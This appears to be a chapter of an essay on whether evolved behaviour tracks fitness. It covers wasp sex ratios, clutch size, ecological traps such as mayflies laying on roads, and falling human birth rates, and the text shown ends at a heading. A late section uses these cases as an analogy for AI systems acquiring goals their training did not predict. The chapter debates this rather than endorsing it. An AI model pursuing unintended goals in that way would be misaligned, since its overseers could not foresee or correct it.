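An animal that pursues proxies for fitness could still behave almost as well as one that pursued fitness directly. To measure how close it comes, biologists need a task for which they can calculate the best behavior exactly. The best-studied task of this kind is choosing how many offspring will be sons.

### Equal spending on sons and daughters

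Every animal born from a mating has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many young in total as the females. Suppose 100 males and 300 females produce 1,200 young. The average male has 12 and the average female has 4, so a mother can expect three times as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter. Alleles that incline mothers to bear sons will spread, and their advantage will shrink as males become more common, disappearing when the sexes are equally common.

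Fisher made this argument in 1930, though Seger and Stubblefield, in *Models of sex ratio evolution*, also credit Darwin and Düsing with helping to establish it. In Fisher's version, parents as a whole put equal resources into sons and daughters at equilibrium, rather than producing equal numbers of each. If a son takes three times as much food to raise as a daughter, 100 males to 300 females is a stable ratio, because a given amount of food yields the same number of grandchildren whether it goes to sons or daughters.

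A species can produce about as many males as females even if most males never breed. In some bark beetles, a male cuts a chamber in a tree and mates with as many as eight females there. The population could grow faster if it produced fewer males, but Hamilton (1967) cites counts showing that about half the young are male, and many of the males die without attracting a mate.

### Mothers that share a patch

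Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton noticed that this isn't true of many small insects. A few mothers lay their eggs in the same fly pupa or fig, the young mate with one another there, and only the daughters leave. A mother's sons therefore compete mostly with their brothers.

Suppose n mothers share each patch and lay equal numbers of eggs. One mother makes a fraction y of her eggs sons, and the others use a fraction x. If each clutch counts as 1, she has 1 − y daughters, and the patch contains y + (n − 1)x sons in all. Her sons win matings in proportion to their numbers. Hamilton's measure of her success is her daughters plus the females that her sons inseminate, which comes to

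w = 1 − 2y + ny / [y + (n − 1)x].

Her best choice is the y at which a small change makes no difference to w:

n(n − 1)x / [y + (n − 1)x]² = 2.

If the whole population uses a fraction that no mutant can improve on, it must be the best reply to itself. Setting y = x turns the square bracket into nx, and the equation gives

x = (n − 1)/2n.

The predicted share of sons is 25 percent for two mothers and 45 percent for ten, and it approaches Fisher's one half for very large groups. For a single mother it is zero, which means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

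An example with two mothers who lay 100 eggs each shows why 25 percent sons is stable. Each mother's score is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons inseminate. If both have 25 sons, each has 75 daughters and her sons inseminate half of the 150 females, for a score of 150. If one switches to 50 sons while the other stays at 25, her score falls to about 133. If she switches to 10 instead, it falls to about 137.

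The mother with 50 sons outscores her neighbor, who gets 117, but selection depends on how she does against mothers in every other patch, who score 150. Hamilton points out that the two mothers would do best as a pair if they had almost no sons, which would give them nearly 200 each. The formula's prediction therefore differs from those of two similar-looking objectives, outdoing one's neighbors and maximizing the group's output.

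Hamilton's formula needs a small correction for wasps because their sons hatch from unfertilized eggs. If a wasp mates with her brother, her daughters inherit some of her alleles through him as well as through her, while her sons have no father and inherit only from her. This makes daughters slightly more valuable. When every patch has n mothers, the corrected fraction of sons is Hamilton's multiplied by (4n − 2)/(4n − 1), which gives about 21.4 percent for two mothers. Hamilton had not derived this correction in 1967, and he couldn't explain why his computer simulation of two wasps per patch settled between 20.5 and 21.5 percent instead of at 25.

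### Tests on wasps

The main laboratory test has used *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Hamilton describes experiments by H. G. Wylie in which wasps produced 20 percent sons under ordinary conditions, but 59 percent when they met both earlier eggs and other wasps on the pupa. The share of sons rose, as fitness maximization predicts, but 59 percent is far too high for two mothers with equal clutches.

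In 1980 John Werren tested what happens when two wasps lay unequal clutches in the same pupa. Suppose the first wasp has left 27 daughters and 3 sons, and the second has only three eggs to add. Three daughters would give her a score of 3, while three sons would be half of the six males and would average 13.5 matings between them, so she should lay only sons. If she could add 30 eggs, only about 22 percent of them should be sons, before the correction for wasp inheritance. Werren found that second wasps with relatively small clutches did lay mostly sons, and that the proportion of sons fell as their share of the eggs rose. Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues found in *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps* that sex ratios in the wild also vary with a mother's share of the eggs.

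A wasp can get the sex ratio right without comparing clutch sizes. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, cite evidence that the first *Nasonia* to lay on a host lays at least three daughters before any sons, while the second lays at least seven sons before any daughters. A second wasp that stops early therefore leaves only sons.

The wasps that pollinate figs breed in conditions like those in Hamilton's model. One or a few females enter a fig, lay their eggs in its flowers and often die inside, so researchers can count their bodies. Their young mate inside the fig before the daughters fly away. In 1985 Edward Allen Herre adapted the formula to species in which the number of mothers varies from fig to fig. He found that species with more inbreeding produced fewer sons for a given number of mothers, as the correction for wasp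 inheritance implies. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical values of 10 percent sons for one mother, 25 percent for two and 40 percent for four.

Greeff and Kjellberg collected data on 25 species and found a looser fit. The proportion of sons almost always rose with the number of mothers, but on average it was 1.5 percentage points too low for two mothers and 4.3 points too low for three. They also doubt that most of the rise comes from wasps counting their rivals. Fig wasps lay mostly sons first and then mostly daughters. If a fig has room for 120 eggs and each wasp lays 12 sons before any daughters, a lone mother produces 10 percent sons. Two mothers have room for 60 eggs each and produce 20 percent, and four have room for 30 each and produce 40 percent. Hamilton's corrected formula gives 21 percent for two and 35 percent for four,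 so a rule that ignores the other wasps comes close to the best ratio.

Some species seem to combine this rule with a real response to the presence of other mothers. In 13 species, at least one set of data shows mothers in shared figs laying more sons each than lone mothers do. But *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* describes experiments in China in which interference between mothers, not adjustment by them, explained the rise.

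The size of the fitness gains helps explain why the fit is good but imperfect. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that in a population that produced equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone mother who switched to 10 percent sons would raise her fitness by 80 percent. Small adjustments near the best number add very little. For one of two mothers with 210 eggs each, the best number of sons is 45, but any number from 42 to 48 gives her at least 99.9 percent of the maximum fitness. The best number also shifts slightly whenever the other mother lays more or fewer eggs than usual.

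### Ants and warblers

Ants provide a more direct test of inclusive fitness, because workers raise their mother's young instead of their own. Male ants have only one copy of each gene, so sisters with the same father get identical genes from him. If the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness is 3/4 to her sisters but only 1/4 to her brothers. If the queen has mated with two males equally, the average relatedness between sisters drops to 1/2. When a population contains both kinds of colony, workers with a once-mated queen should raise mostly females and the others mostly males. Biologists call this pattern split sex ratios.

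In 1994, Liselotte Sundström found that colonies of the Finnish wood ant *Formica truncorum* raised a larger share of females when their queen had mated only once. Two years later, Sundström, Michel Chapuisat and Laurent Keller showed how this bias arises in a related species. Once-mated and multiply mated queens laid similar proportions of male eggs, but in colonies with a once-mated queen, many of the males disappeared before adulthood, apparently because the workers killed them. The workers don't need to know how often the queen mated. Shuker, Reece and colleagues (2004) note in *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment* that social insects seem to respond to the genetic diversity in their colony. Smell is a likely cue, since the daughters of different fathers carry different mixtures of waxy chemicals on their bodies. Jacobus Boomsma and colleagues reported in 2003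 that *Formica truncorum* workers made more mistakes when the fathers' chemical mixtures were hard to tell apart.

Young female Seychelles warblers often stay with their parents and help raise later chicks. *Compensatory and additive helper effects in the cooperatively breeding Seychelles warbler* confirms that helpers increase the total number of feeding trips to the nest and reduce the parents' work. But where insects are scarce, an extra adult eats food that the family needs. To maximize their fitness, parents should therefore have daughters on good territories and sons, who usually leave, on poor ones.

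Jan Komdeur and colleagues reported in 1997 that Seychelles warbler pairs without helpers produced 77 percent sons on poor territories and 13 percent on good ones. When the researchers moved pairs from poor territories to good ones, they switched to mostly daughters. The birds seem to follow a rule that links the sex of the egg to food supply and the number of helpers. A bird's sex depends on which sex chromosome the egg receives, and it is unclear how the female controls this.

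### Cues that animals miss

These successes depend on an animal having a usable cue, and an animal may not respond to a cue even when it matters a great deal to fitness. In *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation* (2004), David Shuker and Stuart West separated two signs that a *Nasonia* wasp has rivals, the presence of other females and the eggs they have laid. The wasps responded mainly to the eggs. Eggs are the cue a wasp would need if rivals usually came one after another, but the wasps relied on them even when several females were present at once.

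*Nasonia* can make fine distinctions with this cue. Males can't fly, so a first brood's sons are often still nearby when the females of a later brood emerge. Shuker, Pen and colleagues (2005), in *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition*, calculated that a second mother should therefore lay different proportions of sons in a fresh pupa and in one that already holds eggs. The best proportion for each pupa also depends on whether the other pupa holds eggs and who laid them. The wasps adjusted their proportions in the predicted directions.

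Yet females of the same species do not adjust the sex ratio of their broods according to whether they mated with a brother. In theory, a wasp that mated with her brother should produce a smaller proportion of sons than one that mated with a stranger, because she shares more alleles with her daughters. With five mothers on a patch, the predicted gap is about 50 percentage points. Shuker, Reece and colleagues bred wasps whose mates were brothers or unrelated males and counted the broods of 373 females. They could have detected a gap of less than 4 points but found no significant difference, and pooling ten tests gave the same result.

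The wasps may have no reliable way to recognize a brother, or males might defeat any attempt to do so. A male passes on his genes only through daughters, so every male would gain by smelling like a brother. Some other wasps do respond to kinship. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, discuss species in which the proportion of sons depends on whether the mothers sharing a host are sisters.

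Some failures may instead reflect a factor missing from the theory. *Sclerodermus* wasps produce very few sons even when many mothers share a host. Iritani, West and Abe (2021), in *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios*, show that cooperation between related females could favor extra daughters. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, think cooperation hasn't explained the observed sex ratios, and propose that some mothers suppress the production of sons by others. Both explanations are plausible. But if biologists can revise the theory whenever animals depart from it, the resulting fit is weaker evidence for the theory than a correct prediction made in advance.

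The results for vertebrates are much weaker than the warblers suggest. West and Sheldon, in *Constraints in the Evolution of Sex Ratio Adjustment*, combined studies of birds that tested two clear predictions from theory. Parents without helpers should have more young of the helping sex, and females with attractive mates should have more sons, since the sons may inherit their father's looks. On average, the birds shifted their sex ratios in the predicted direction. The presence of helpers explained about 16 percent of the variation in sex ratio between families, and the mate's attractiveness explained about 4 percent. Reliably detecting an effect of the average size would take about 120 observations, and few of the studies had that many.

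A wasp can choose the sex of each egg by fertilizing it or not, which might help wasps adjust their sex ratios better than birds do, but West and Sheldon found that information mattered too. Some wasps lay one egg per host and tend to put daughters in large hosts, since females gain more from growing large. Host size explained 19 percent of the variation in sex ratio among species that kill or paralyze the host immediately, but only 5 percent among species whose hosts keep growing, where size is a worse guide to how much food the young will have. Birds responding to helpers did about as well as the wasps that kill or paralyze their hosts immediately.

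In mammals, it is often unclear even whether a mother in good condition would gain more fitness from sons or daughters. Robert Trivers and Dan Willard proposed in 1973 that she should have sons, because a strong son can win many mates while a weak one may win none. But if daughters inherit their mother's territory, she may do better to have daughters. Wild and West (2007), in *Sex Allocation Theory for Vertebrates*, add that daughters who settle near one another may compete for food, which changes the calculation again. Many tests rely on a verbal argument that doesn't establish which of these effects is strongest, so researchers can find a bias in either direction and explain it afterward.

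### How many eggs to lay

Clutch size has turned out to be harder to predict, although it looks like a simpler problem. In 1947 the ornithologist David Lack proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that produces the most surviving young. Each chick gets less food in a larger brood, so suppose 50 percent of chicks survive in a brood of six, 45 percent in a brood of eight and 30 percent in a brood of ten. The expected numbers of survivors are 3, 3.6 and 3, so Lack's proposal predicts that the bird will lay eight eggs.

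Researchers can test how closely clutch size tracks fitness by moving chicks between nests. Great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, usually lay eight or nine eggs, but Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins calculated in 1987 that broods of about twelve left the most survivors. They suggested that large broods do especially badly in poor years. Suppose a family line that lays large clutches doubles in good years and shrinks to 40 percent of its size in bad ones, while a line that lays smaller clutches grows by 20 percent in good years and shrinks by 10 percent in bad ones. The first line has the higher average growth rate, but after one good year and one bad year it has shrunk to 80 percent of its original size, while the second has grown to 108 percent.

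Richard Pettifor, Perrins and Robin McCleery offered another explanation in 1988. Parents differ in how many chicks they can feed, and those who lay twelve eggs may be the ones able to raise twelve young. When the researchers added or removed chicks, pairs tended to do best with about as many chicks as they had laid eggs. The population's average clutch can therefore look too small even if most pairs lay about the right number for themselves.

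Lack's calculation also leaves out the parents' later broods. In the Netherlands, Cor Dijkstra, Serge Daan and colleagues gave some kestrels extra chicks. The parents hunted more and raised more young that season, but were less likely to survive to breed again. Counting both effects, parents with unaltered broods had the highest fitness. In a later analysis of kestrels found dead, 60 percent of the parents given two extra chicks had died by the end of the first winter, compared with 29 percent of those with normal or reduced broods.

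Daan's group also worked out a rule that would produce sensible clutch sizes. A kestrel that finds plenty of food in spring starts laying earlier, and early clutches are larger. Later in the season, females start sitting on their eggs sooner after they begin to lay, and the researchers proposed that sitting stops them from producing more. A kestrel following this rule needs to respond only to food and the date, without estimating how many chicks will survive.

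The severe harm to the kestrels is probably not typical. Eric VanderWerf's 1992 meta-analysis found that birds can usually raise more young than they lay eggs for, so something beyond Lack's calculation must be keeping clutches small. The obvious explanation was that raising more young makes parents less likely to survive. But when Eduardo Santos and Shinichi Nakagawa pooled the experiments in 2012, they found that parents with enlarged broods survived about as well as parents with normal ones. Males with enlarged broods did survive less well than males with reduced broods, but females showed no such difference.

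In 2025 Lucy Winder, Mirre Simons and Terry Burke found that enlarging a brood reduced the parents' survival slightly, while birds that naturally laid more eggs survived better. Differences in the quality of parents therefore hide the cost in observational studies. The cost was still negligible unless the brood was larger than the species ever produces naturally. If a bird loses little by laying one egg more or fewer, selection on the exact number will be weak, and a close match to the best number would be surprising.

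### Does this count as hitting the target?

The sex-ratio results are good evidence that selection favored something close to inclusive fitness. Wasps that maximized the output of their patch, or that outdid their neighbors, would have produced different numbers of sons, and the actual broods are much closer to what Hamilton predicted. Some chromosomes distort the sex ratio for their own benefit, but most mothers still produce roughly the ratio that benefits the rest of their genes.

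Sex ratios in wasps are a favorable case for finding behavior that closely tracks fitness. A mother's ratio of sons to daughters greatly affects her number of grandchildren, and the best ratio depends on a few facts that she can partly detect. Biologists chose to study sex ratios so closely because the best ratio is easy to calculate. Nobody can calculate the best way to court a mate or choose a friend to within a few percentage points, so we don't know whether animals do these things equally well.

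A close fit between behavior and fitness also doesn't show that selection instilled fitness as a goal, because selection acts on behavior. As far as anyone can tell, nothing in a fig wasp's brain represents grandchildren, and the wasp has no backup plan for getting them if laying male eggs first stops working.

That becomes a problem when the cues change. If twelve mothers shared the imaginary fig with room for 120 eggs, each would lay ten sons, and no daughters would leave the fig. Hamilton's formula gives about 45 percent sons for twelve mothers, and never more than half for mothers with equal clutches. Real fig wasps do produce mostly sons when researchers crowd unnaturally large numbers of them into a fig. Greeff and Kjellberg argue that such experiments can't show that selection failed, because selection never acted on situations that didn't arise. They are right, and for the same reason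 a good fit in ordinary figs is poor evidence of what the wasps would do in unfamiliar ones.

Animals make similar mistakes outside the laboratory. Females of the fig wasp *Ceratosolen galili* change their sex ratio when they share a fig with females of another species, *C. arabicus*, as if the two broods were going to compete for mates. In *Reproductive strategies under multiparasitism in natural populations of the parasitoid wasp Nasonia*, Grillenberger, Van De Zande and colleagues found that two *Nasonia* species also treat each other's broods as they would their own species'. The brood experiments on birds rely on a similar mistake. Great tits and kestrels feed the extra chicks that researchers put in their nests, even though the chicks are not their own.

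## How do selected drives fail outside the conditions that shaped them?

A great tit feeds a strange chick because it responds to an open beak in the nest. That cue used to indicate something important for fitness, since the beak nearly always belonged to the bird's own young until researchers put other chicks there. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) describe the general pattern, in which animals judge their surroundings by cues and rapid change can break the link between a cue and what it used to indicate.

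Selection tests a response only on the cues that animals actually meet. Suppose the females of some beetle are 36 to 44 millimeters long, and the larger ones lay more eggs. One male approaches the largest shiny brown object he can see, while another does the same but ignores anything longer than 44 millimeters. If females are the only shiny brown objects around, the two males make the same choices and leave the same number of offspring. Selection can't favor the second male's size limit, and will tend to remove it if it takes extra nerve cells. The males behave differently only when they meet a longer shiny brown object, such as a discarded beer bottle, which the first male approaches and the second ignores.

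Biologists use several overlapping terms for such failures. A supernormal stimulus is an altered version of a natural cue that provokes a stronger response than the natural one. The response may be harmless, and many supernormal stimuli exist only in experiments. A mismatch occurs when present conditions differ from those under which a trait was selected, making the trait less useful or harmful. It doesn't require an exaggerated cue; a hare that turns white in winter is mismatched if the snow comes late. An ecological trap is a habitat that animals prefer after a rapid environmental change, even though they would have higher fitness in another habitat within reach. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* uses "evolutionary trap" for a wider set of errors, such as eating a newly arrived toxic species or ignoring an unfamiliar predator. Animals can also make the opposite error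 and avoid places that look dangerous but are safe.

### Gull chicks and oversized eggs

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied how herring gull chicks beg by showing them cardboard heads with patches of different colors on the bill. In his original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one like that on their parents' bills. Tinbergen decided that he had distorted the result by showing the red-patched model more often than the others, and he later adjusted his figures. Textbooks often cite the experiment as showing that the chicks prefer red.

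Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) later tested the experiment properly in *Tinbergen revisited*. When they showed the red model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, the chicks lost interest in it and it didn't rank first. It ranked first when they showed all the models equally often. Tinbergen was right about the chicks, although he had never run the experiment he later described. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate had noticed discrepancies between Tinbergen's data sheets and his publications, and that students on ten Cate's course suggested repeating the experiment.

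Tinbergen and Perdeck also reported in 1950 that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white rings than at a model of a gull's head. In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) tested this on 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent. On average, they pecked 21.7 times in 30 seconds at the rod and 17.1 times at a flat model of an adult's head.

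The size of the effect depended heavily on which other models the chicks saw. In one series of tests the rod got twice as many pecks as the ordinary head, but in another it got only about a tenth more, a difference that could have been due to chance. Most of the other models in that series shared at least three of the rod's features, which Ross-Smith thinks may have made the chicks peck more at everything.

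Ross-Smith also added the rod's features to the ordinary head one at a time. White stripes added 6.7 pecks per 30 seconds, red coloring 3.5, extra length 0.6 and thinness 0.1, though only the effect of the stripes was statistically clear. These add up to about 11, close to the 10.5 extra pecks that the complete rod drew over the ordinary head in the same tests. The chicks seem to respond to the sum of the attractive features, whether or not the result still looks like a gull.

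However, the effect had limits. A rod 3 millimeters wide got 18.6 pecks, compared with 13.3 for a 1-millimeter rod and 15.7 for a 12-millimeter rod. A response that selection has never tested still isn't random, because it depends on how the nervous system works. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and found two common patterns. When a stimulus becomes more intense, as when a call gets louder, the response often keeps growing well beyond the familiar range. When the amount of stimulation stays the same and only its arrangement changes, the response peaks close to what the animal already knows.

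Eggs produce similar effects. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends decorated about 200 fake eggs with different patterns, and made others that were giant or square. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he and his students replaced real eggs with these fakes in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. Ross-Smith lists herring gulls, oystercatchers and greylag geese among the birds that respond more strongly to eggs of certain sizes or colors than to normal ones.

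Why chicks like the rod is still unclear. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the red spot looks long and thin, but Ross-Smith's model of that view got no more pecks than the ordinary head. Chicks may also like the rod because it resembles food, since parents feed them many worms when they are young, and worms can be thin, reddish and ringed. Chicks did tend to choose food with some of the rod's features, but Ross-Smith couldn't rule out that the preference is an accident of how their nervous system works. Someone who knew what chicks eat might have predicted the preference if it comes from food, but such an accident would be much harder to predict.

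### Bottles and bridges

*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) reports that males of the Australian beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* tried to mate with stubbies, which are short beer bottles. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the color of the glass and the light reflecting off its small bumps attracted the males. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) describes their experiment. They set four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed him. One male stayed on a bottle while ants bit his genitals.

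Six males are enough to show that males can mistake a bottle for a female, but not that they prefer bottles. Testing for a preference would require giving males a choice between the two. The bottle is therefore clearly an evolutionary trap, but it may or may not be a supernormal stimulus.

Mayflies make a more harmful mistake. Their young live in water, and females find water by looking for polarized light, whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* explains that this was a good cue for aquatic insects because shallow water is the main natural source of such light. Asphalt, glass and black plastic also polarize light, so females can mistake them for water.

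*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes swarms at a bridge over the Danube in 2012 and 2013. Females fly upstream before laying, following the light reflected from the river. The bridge interrupted this reflected light, its lamps attracted the insects, and huge numbers laid their eggs on the dry road. Earlier observers recorded 1.5 million mayflies in one night on a single lit road surface.

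*Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports an experiment on another mayfly species that supports the explanation. The experiment compared smooth black plastic, which polarizes light strongly, with an adjacent black surface textured like a rose petal, which hardly polarizes it. The plastic attracted the most mayflies, the petal texture attracted almost none, and a glass-covered version of the petal texture fell in between. Some females laid eggs on the test surfaces.

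### How much harm traps do

Animals prefer an ecological trap to better habitat, so it fills up first, whereas an ordinary poor habitat fills up only after the better ones are full. Theory therefore predicts that a trap will usually drive a local population extinct, according to the review *When good animals love bad habitats*, but the review also called the evidence for traps largely anecdotal. A later review, *Ecological traps* (2016), found that most researchers had studied animals' behavior in a few neighboring patches of habitat, which reveals little about whether whole populations decline. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, instead simulated networks of linked populations. In their simulations, traps did the most damage when they made up a large share of the habitat, were very attractive and greatly reduced fitness.

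Many changed habitats are not traps. *What do we know (and need to know)* (2021) combined 646 results on 29 animal species in and around cities. Many of the species preferred the more urban sites and did as well or better there. The results varied a great deal between studies, which could hardly include species that cities had already wiped out. Even so, we shouldn't infer from the mayflies that drives usually fail when conditions change.

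Selection can also correct a bad response, but the speed varies widely. In Hawaii, parasites find male crickets by their song, and males in several populations have evolved to be silent. *Rapid parallel adaptation despite gene flow in silent crickets* describes the change as extremely rapid and notes that fast adaptation often involves simple genetic changes that disable something. Selection can disable a song much more easily than it can build a new ability, such as telling asphalt from water.

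In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) tried to change the food preferences of spider mites by breeding them selectively for ten generations. The mites still chose cucumber over tomato, even though cucumber had become the worse choice by the end. Learning is faster than selection, but *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps give an animal only one chance to respond. For example, a mayfly that lays her eggs on a road has no later breeding season in which to use what she might have learned.

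Fast adaptation sometimes creates the trap. Ranchers brought a foreign weed, a kind of plantain, to a meadow in Carson City, Nevada, where Edith's checkerspot butterflies had been laying their eggs on a native plant. Field experiments in the 1970s found strong selection for using the weed. Singer (2011), in *Butterflies fall off anthropogenic adaptive peak and meet their doom*, put the heritability of the females' preference at around 0.9. Inherited differences thus accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in preference among females, so selection could change it quickly. The butterflies came to depend on the weed. UT News' *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction* reports that ranching ended in 2005, the weed was no longer usable, and the population soon died out. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*,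 found that butterflies that used only the native plant recolonized the meadow in 2013 and 2014.

### Sugar, fat and sweeteners

People often explain modern overeating in the same way. The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli* counts sugary drinks and French fries as supernormal stimuli and attributes obesity to such stimuli. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* gives the example of chocolate, which combines sugar and fat, both rewarding, in recipes that manufacturers adjust for the greatest effect.

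The label is questionable. Honey is about four-fifths sugar, and our ancestors ate it when they could get it. The biggest change is that sweet and fatty food is now cheap and always available, so our appetite for it is mismatched to our environment even if no modern food is more intense than honey or animal fat.

Experiments suggest that sugar and fat don't fully explain overeating. In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health housed 20 adults in a clinic and let them eat as much as they liked, with two weeks of ultra-processed meals and two of unprocessed ones. The meals offered contained equal amounts of sugar, fat, salt and fiber, yet people ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They also ate faster, so softer and denser food may be part of the reason. But in a British trial that Samuel Dicken and colleagues published in 2025, both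 diets followed official healthy-eating guidelines, and people lost about 2 percent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1 percent on ultra-processed food.

Another version of the mismatch account is that people gain weight because bodies adapted to foraging burn too little energy at a desk. In a 2025 study, Amanda McGrosky, Herman Pontzer and colleagues compared more than 4,000 adults from 34 populations, including hunter-gatherers and farmers. Differences in energy use explained only about a tenth of the extra body fat in richer populations. Diet is therefore the likelier cause, but this result doesn't show which feature of it matters.

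A taste for sugar could harm a modern person's health while only slightly reducing their fitness, measured in descendants. Heart disease and diabetes do most of their damage after people have finished having children, and cheap calories keep many children alive who would once have starved.

Non-caloric sweeteners provide sweetness without the energy it once signaled, much as contraception allows sex without reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares use sucralose as their example, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

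Artificial sweeteners only partly fool the body. In 2025, Kathleen Page's group at the University of Southern California gave 75 adults a sucralose drink, a sugar drink and plain water on separate days. Sucralose left them hungrier than sugar did, and it increased blood flow in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control appetite. So the drive to eat depends on signals that arrive after swallowing as well as on taste. People who drink diet cola also know that it has no calories and have often chosen it for that reason, whereas the beetle on the bottle doesn't know it is making a mistake and gains nothing from it.

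### Could anyone have predicted the failures?

Yudkowsky thinks an observer could not have predicted which foods humans would come to prefer. He imagines aliens who study human evolution and work out that we will crave fat, sugar and salt. They might then expect our favorite treat to be raw bear fat covered in honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, rather than ice cream. He concludes that even detailed knowledge of how an AI was trained would not be enough to predict what it would later want.

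The blogger Signore Galilei tested this in *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) by serving rendered bear fat with honey and salt at a writers' retreat. The version on the forum LessWrong, *And it was surprisingly good*, includes a survey that six of the ten or so tasters filled in. Three rated ice cream higher, two preferred the bear fat and one gave both full marks. Both averaged 8.5 out of 10.

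Signore Galilei acknowledges the taste test's weaknesses. The tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat, it was a novelty, and they compared it with ice cream from memory. Yudkowsky replied that the dish was not a popular supermarket treat, and guessed that some of his admirers were determined to prove him wrong.

Other commenters said that supermarkets were the wrong test because bears are dangerous, slow to breed and expensive to feed. They argued that an alien who briefly considered farming would have predicted cream from a domesticated plant-eater and sugar from a plant. One added that cream is easier to digest in quantity than pure fat because its fat is already dispersed in water. Another suggested that the aliens' recipe, if it need not be raw or come from a bear, is close to maple-glazed bacon, which is popular.

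These explanations are easier to find when you already know the answer. One reader asked for an equally specific prediction about something the predictor didn't already know. The commenter who had raised the points about farming and digestion thought this was the wrong request, because people can notice where their tastes are leading and correct them long before anyone invents ice cream.

If people like bear fat as much as ice cream and eat less of it only because bears are hard to farm, the example also counts against Yudkowsky's wider argument. He expects an agent's behavior to become harder to predict as it gains power, but here more power over nature would make people eat more as the aliens guessed. The reader who noticed this still expected Yudkowsky to be right in the long run, because people who could design any food and alter their own taste buds would probably choose foods much stranger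 than either.

In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist, Simplicia, argues that aliens who watched our ancestors could have predicted that civilized humans would care about "sex and sugar and fun rather than allele frequencies." Her pessimistic opponent, Doomimir, agrees that sane aliens would have predicted this, and adds that they would also predict that today's language models will care about things for which humans have no words. The two disagree about whether anyone on Earth can make the same sort of prediction for an AI.

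Simplicia's claim is the more plausible one about humans, and the animal cases support it. *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction*, written by Singer and Parmesan's colleagues at the UT Jackson School of Geosciences, quotes Singer as saying that a 1993 paper predicted the extinction in the meadow 12 years before the ranching stopped. Pest controllers build ecological traps on purpose. Robertson et al. (2017) review ways to choose a cue, exaggerate it and keep the pest from evolving an escape, and conclude that such traps work. But *Ecological traps*, a study of birds in nest boxes, says we have limited ability to predict where traps will form by themselves.

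The successful predictions all relied on knowing which cue the animal follows. Researchers who knew that mayflies look for polarized light could predict that they would lay eggs on a bridge, and which coating would keep them off a solar panel. Nobody could have worked out the egg-laying from Hamilton's rule. Similarly, aliens who knew only that selection favors inclusive fitness would have had little reason to expect sucralose. They could have seen that something like it was possible if they had also watched people put up with bee stings to get honey and noticed that the tongue responds to sweetness rather than to calories.

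## Do modern humans still pursue genetic fitness?

Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and birth rates have fallen almost everywhere. Yet more than eight billion people are alive, most adults become parents, and a few men go to great lengths to father children they will never raise. Writers who disagree about whether selection failed with humans often use these facts to answer different questions. People could fall far short of maximizing their fitness and still value something close to it. The human population could be large regardless of what people want, and selection could still be acting on how many children they have.

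### Birth rates

The average woman had 2.2 children in 2024, down from about five in the 1960s, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025). A population with low mortality needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and more than two thirds of people live in countries below that level. Fertility is below 1.0 in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that the US rate has fallen to a record low of 1.6.

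The world as a whole may have dropped below replacement too, which the UN didn't expect until after 2050. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that puts the peak of world population in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does. They warn against naming 2026 as the exact year fertility fell below replacement. The competing estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child per woman, which may be less than the error in the statistics (*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*).

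People have far fewer children than they could raise. This is better evidence that they have stopped pursuing fitness than contraception alone, because a mother who spaces her births may raise more children than one who doesn't. In 1950, married women among the Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, had about ten children each by the end of their childbearing years. About 99 percent of American children now survive to adulthood, so a couple who had ten children could expect nearly all of them to grow up.

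Helping relatives can't make up for having fewer children. By Hamilton's rule, someone who has two fewer children in order to help a full sibling breaks even only if the sibling raises four more children than they otherwise would. Few people have such a sibling in a country where the average woman has 1.6 children.

### Sperm donors

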